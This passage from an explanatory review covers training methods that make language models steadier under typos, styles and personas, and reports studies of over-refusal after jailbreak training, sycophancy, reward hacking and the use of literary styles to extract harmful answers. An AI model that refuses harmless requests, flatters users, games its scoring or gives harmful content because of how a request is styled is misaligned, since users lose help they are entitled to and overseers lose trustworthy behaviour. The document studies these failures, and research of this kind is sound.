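It is unclear how much the data helped, because the report's account of it includes no score for a model trained without it. The data made up about one in 4,300 of the examples used at this stage and 0.007% of the tokens. Jais 3 scores 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the models it started from, but it also received over 200 billion tokens of further pretraining.

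The developers built another set of 10,000 prompts for misspellings with more than one plausible correction, such as "Duba", which could mean Dubai or the Saudi city of Duba. The model was supposed to assume the likelier reading when that was safe and to ask when a wrong guess could mislead. They left this set out because the final model no longer had the weakness. This is the closest thing to a measured improvement, but any part of the training could have caused it. Leaving the set out may also have kept the model from learning to ask for clarification when the meaning is obvious.

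### Consistency training

Gemma had to answer the misspelt question directly. A model could instead answer the correctly spelt question, then learn to give the same answer to the misspelt one. This is the idea behind consistency training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on jailbreaks and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

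The method needs a clean prompt $p$ and an altered prompt $p'$, which adds something that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, $p$ might ask for the sum of 2 and 2, while in $p'$ the user also says that they like the answer 5. In the output-based version, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model $\pi_0$ first writes an answer $y$ to the clean prompt. Training then makes the same answer more likely after the altered prompt by minimising

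$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p'), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid p).$$

The activation-based version (ACT) works on what the model computes while it reads the prompt, before it writes anything. If $h_{t,l}(p)$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is the average squared distance

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname{mean}_{t,l}\, \bigl\lVert h^{\theta}_{t,l}(p') - h^{0}_{t,l}(p) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

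The average covers only the tokens in the ending that both prompts share, because training on every position gave unstable results. ACT changes the model's weights, whereas activation capping intervenes each time the model runs.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help a model resist a user's wrong suggestion. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the altered prompt. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. With ACT instead of the copying, it resisted 64% of the time.

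Across five models, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. They differed much more on jailbreaks. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest commercial model tested.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

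On one of the two jailbreak sets, BCT cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. But in a test of only 191 harmless requests, the trained model refused about a quarter, substantially more than before. Those requests were ones that look harmful, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals.

The false refusals are unsurprising because every target answer in the jailbreak training was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues say they left out the alarming but harmless requests that developers normally add, so that they could compare the methods in isolation. The Jais 3 developers did include similar examples, on religious and regional subjects. They took 1,761 prompts that an earlier model had answered badly and made twelve variants of each. Some were hostile rewordings that the model should still refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same topic that it should answer.

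BCT may also make answers less varied. Irpan and colleagues noticed that models trained with ACT explained their refusals more, and more often played along with a role while withholding the dangerous information. They suspect that BCT narrows the wording because it trains on exact tokens, but they based this on reading responses and did not measure diversity.

### Copying the clean answer's mistakes

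Consistency training assumes that the clean answer is good. The BCT loss shows why. Averaged over all the answers the original model might give to the clean prompt, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p')\bigr] = H\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid p)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid p)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p')\bigr).$$

The first term is the entropy of the original model's clean answers, which training can't change. The second measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and it reaches zero when they are identical. The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. If the model gets a clean question wrong 10% of the time, perfect training makes it get the altered question wrong 10% of the time too. ACT has the same problem, because a model trained to copy the activations behind a mistake learns the mistake too.

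Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when they are clean and 70 when they are misspelt, and those 70 include 3 that it gets wrong when they are clean. If it always gave a misspelt question the same answer as the clean version, its score on the misspelt questions would rise to 90, but it would lose those 3. This consistency would also remove a warning sign, since a user who doubts a wrong answer and asks again in different words would get the same mistake.

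Irpan and colleagues avoided this in the jailbreak training by keeping only prompts where the clean answer was safe. A developer training on typos could similarly keep only prompts where the clean answer is correct, but checking that requires an answer key, which open-ended advice rarely has.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested the danger on models deliberately given one of four faults. Consistency training reduced some faults, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but made others worse, especially sycophancy. This seems to contradict the DeepMind result, probably because DeepMind's clean prompts contained no opinion for the model to agree with, so the clean answers weren't sycophantic. A model that flatters users however they word a prompt has no such answers to learn from. The paper recommends reducing sycophancy before consistency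 training and checking for new faults afterwards. The faults it tested were artificial, so naturally occurring ones may behave differently.

A correct answer to the clean prompt can still be the wrong target, because a user's fear or simple English can be a good reason to answer differently. If developers treat these features as noise, the model will learn to ignore them. The method doesn't identify which differences matter, so developers have to decide that for each kind of change.

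This is also a problem when the aim is a steadier persona. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work that used consistency training to reduce persona drift. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies it to prompts containing innocuous biographical facts that together suggest a particular person, such as Hitler, and can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. The researchers trained models on facts about one figure and tested them on 43 others, including benign ones. A model is clearly better if it no longer adopts Hitler's identity, but if it also stops adopting a harmless singer's, it may be steadier or just worse at role-play. Only testing it with explicit requests for role-play would show which.

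Irpan and colleagues did not test typos or dialect. BCT would need no changes to handle typos, since a program can misspell any clean prompt. ACT is less suitable because it compares only the shared ending of the two prompts, and a typo in the last word would leave almost nothing to compare.

### Safety examples in a matching style

Training on a single style can also make a model less safe in that style, even if all the examples are harmless. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from existing tests and removed the words that set the form of the answer, so that "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". Of 36 models, 32 gave more harmful answers to the full requests than to the shortened ones.

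This comparison doesn't isolate style very well, because "create a list of" also turns a topic into a request. Without those words, a model may respond with a definition, which is less likely to be harmful. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because they compare how models respond to requests in the same style before and after the models are trained.

In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) finished models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style. Some models received no safety examples, some received safety examples in their original mixed styles, and others received 50 rewritten in the style of the training data. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points. The last two columns show how much more often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers in that style to GPT-4o's.

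| Style | Harmful answers: no safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matched safety examples | Style quality: no safety examples | Style quality: matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +16.8 | +16.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | +7.5 | +7.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | +19.7 | +16.4 |
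| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Matched examples more than restored the lost safety in all six styles, although they made up only about half a percent of the training data. Harmful answers could drop so much in Shakespearean English because the original model had often given them in that style. Style quality fell slightly, by at most 3.3 points.

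Matching the style of the safety examples matters less when the training data is already varied. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on Dolly, a public collection of mixed instructions, ordinary safety examples lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.7 points, and style-matched examples lowered it by 4.5.

Users request these styles for the model's answers, so the results may not carry over to slang or misspelling in the users' own typing. But Kim and colleagues' experiment with a dialect classifier suggests that small amounts of matching data can help there too. Training on fifty examples of refusing in verse might also make a model refuse harmless requests for poems, but the main comparisons did not count false refusals, so the table would not show this.

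### How much of the character developers specify

Another approach is to define the assistant's character more clearly. In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had left it badly underspecified. The first chat models had to predict what a helpful AI assistant would say, although their training text contained no such assistant. Instructions to be helpful and harmless left most of its personality open. Later models could fill the gap with what people had written about chatbots, including researchers' fears that AI would turn against its makers.

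If this is right, we should expect some sensitivity to style. When a character description doesn't specify how the assistant reacts to an insult or an empty message, the model has to infer the reaction from context. This would also help explain why one line of system prompt was enough to stop Opus 5 from treating three dashes as the start of a document.

Jan, in *Jan's Shortform*, praised the essay but thought it underestimated post-training, which has grown much longer. Jan argued that enough reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms in a model instead of just selecting among its existing characters. nostalgebraist replied that models do represent the assistant as a character. For example, developers can change how an assistant behaves by training it on documents that describe it, and training it to write insecure code changes its behaviour well beyond coding. This is good evidence that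 the character matters, but it doesn't settle what much heavier reinforcement learning would do.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, evhub, agreed with nearly everything in the essay except its claim that writing about dangerous AI substantially helps to create it.

As a remedy, nostalgebraist later suggested writing the assistant as a complete character, so that its helpfulness and refusals follow from who it is. Anthropic already did something similar in its character training, where a written description sets out Claude's traits and a model judges possible answers by how well they fit. But Anthropic's *Assistant axis* says that even the people shaping the assistant "don't fully know" who it is, because associations in the training data also affect its personality.

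A small trial gives some support for fuller character descriptions. In *Alignment fine tuning is character writing*, a writer reports asking a model to play a character from their own fiction. A short description didn't work well, but with the whole story in the prompt, the model responded as the character would, even in situations far from the plot. The post argues that a vague persona produces a crude stereotype. The trial relied on one writer's judgement of one character and used prompting instead of training.

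### Which characters the assistant learns from

*Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 study, gives stronger evidence about training. Its experiments beyond the sabotage one show how subtle the lessons can be and which characters models learn them from.

In one study, researchers wrote 4,000 stories about a helper who gives good advice on spreadsheets and never complains, but whose body language suggests dislike of the work. They then trained Kimi-K2.6 on these stories and asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time. The figure was 43% after stories with neutral body language and 66% after stories about a helper who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The preference also extended to tasks the stories never mentioned, such as logic puzzles.

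The researchers then gave helpful and dismissive characters different habits. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows, with the animals swapped in half the runs. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The assistant learns more from characters who resemble it, which the study calls the affinity effect.

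Even incidental details about a character could affect how much the assistant learned. It adopted habits from characters with mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for otherwise identical characters with items from less prestigious ones. A developer who writes stories to teach patience could therefore get weaker results than expected because of who the patient characters are, or pass on unintended traits.

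The effect also limits how steady character training can make a model. When a system prompt told the trained model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' habit. So the model had learned both habits, and its current persona determined which one appeared. A developer might use stories about kind, careful helpers to teach a model to stay accurate when a user is rude. But if something in the conversation first moves the model away from its helpful persona, it may not apply that lesson. Character training may therefore work better alongside methods that keep the persona itself stable, though the study didn't test this.

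### Whether models still adopt a requested style

All this training does not seem to have made assistants too rigid to change their manner on request. In August, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B with and without a request for a particular format. Every model used the format in at least 18 of 20 cases when the prompt asked for it, and in no more than 5 when it didn't.

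This is evidence against the crudest kind of rigidity. But the test was small and meant only to check that the main experiment would work. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The test also measured whether the models followed explicit requests for a format, so it doesn't show whether they can write in a surprising way or keep a difficult voice over many pages.

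The main experiment shows that following instructions about how to respond can itself cause problems. Jalal-Kamali asked for help with mildly questionable plans and told the models to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning. The models mostly complied, from 65% of the time for Opus 4.7 to 96% for Qwen. Opus helped while objecting to the instruction in 17 of 100 cases and refused in 8. GPT-5 helped while objecting in 5 and refused in 16. The other four models hardly ever did either. A developer may want a model to drop headings on request but not necessary warnings, and a single obedience score would not distinguish the two.

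### What to measure together

Combining several measures into one number can hide what training has made worse. Irpan and colleagues chose their training settings by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, $2ab/(a+b)$. If $a$ is the share of jailbreaks resisted and $b$ the share of harmless requests answered, BCT scores about 84 and ACT about 73 in the table for Gemini. A company whose users are mostly honest people with awkward questions might still reasonably prefer ACT, but it would need to see $a$ and $b$ separately to make that choice.

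Each measure below can also mislead by itself, because a bad model could do well on it.

| Measure | How to test it | A bad model that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Ask each question several times in clean and altered form, and subtract the changes that occur with identical prompts | One that always makes the same mistake |
| False refusals | Ask harmless requests in every style, alongside harmful ones | One that helps with everything, if the tester leaves out the harmful requests |
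| Output diversity | Collect many answers to the same open-ended request, with and without verbalized sampling | One that writes nonsense |
| Compliance with a requested style | Ask for a format or tone in both tidy and messy prompts | One that omits a safety warning when asked to be brief |

Developers should run all four tests on the same model before and after training, at the size they intend to release. The tests should also include prompts written in one style that ask for another, such as "yo can u do me a proper formal letter to my landlord about the damp". A steady and flexible model would write the formal letter. A model that mirrors its users may write a chatty one, and a model that has learned to treat slang as suspect may refuse or ask needless questions.
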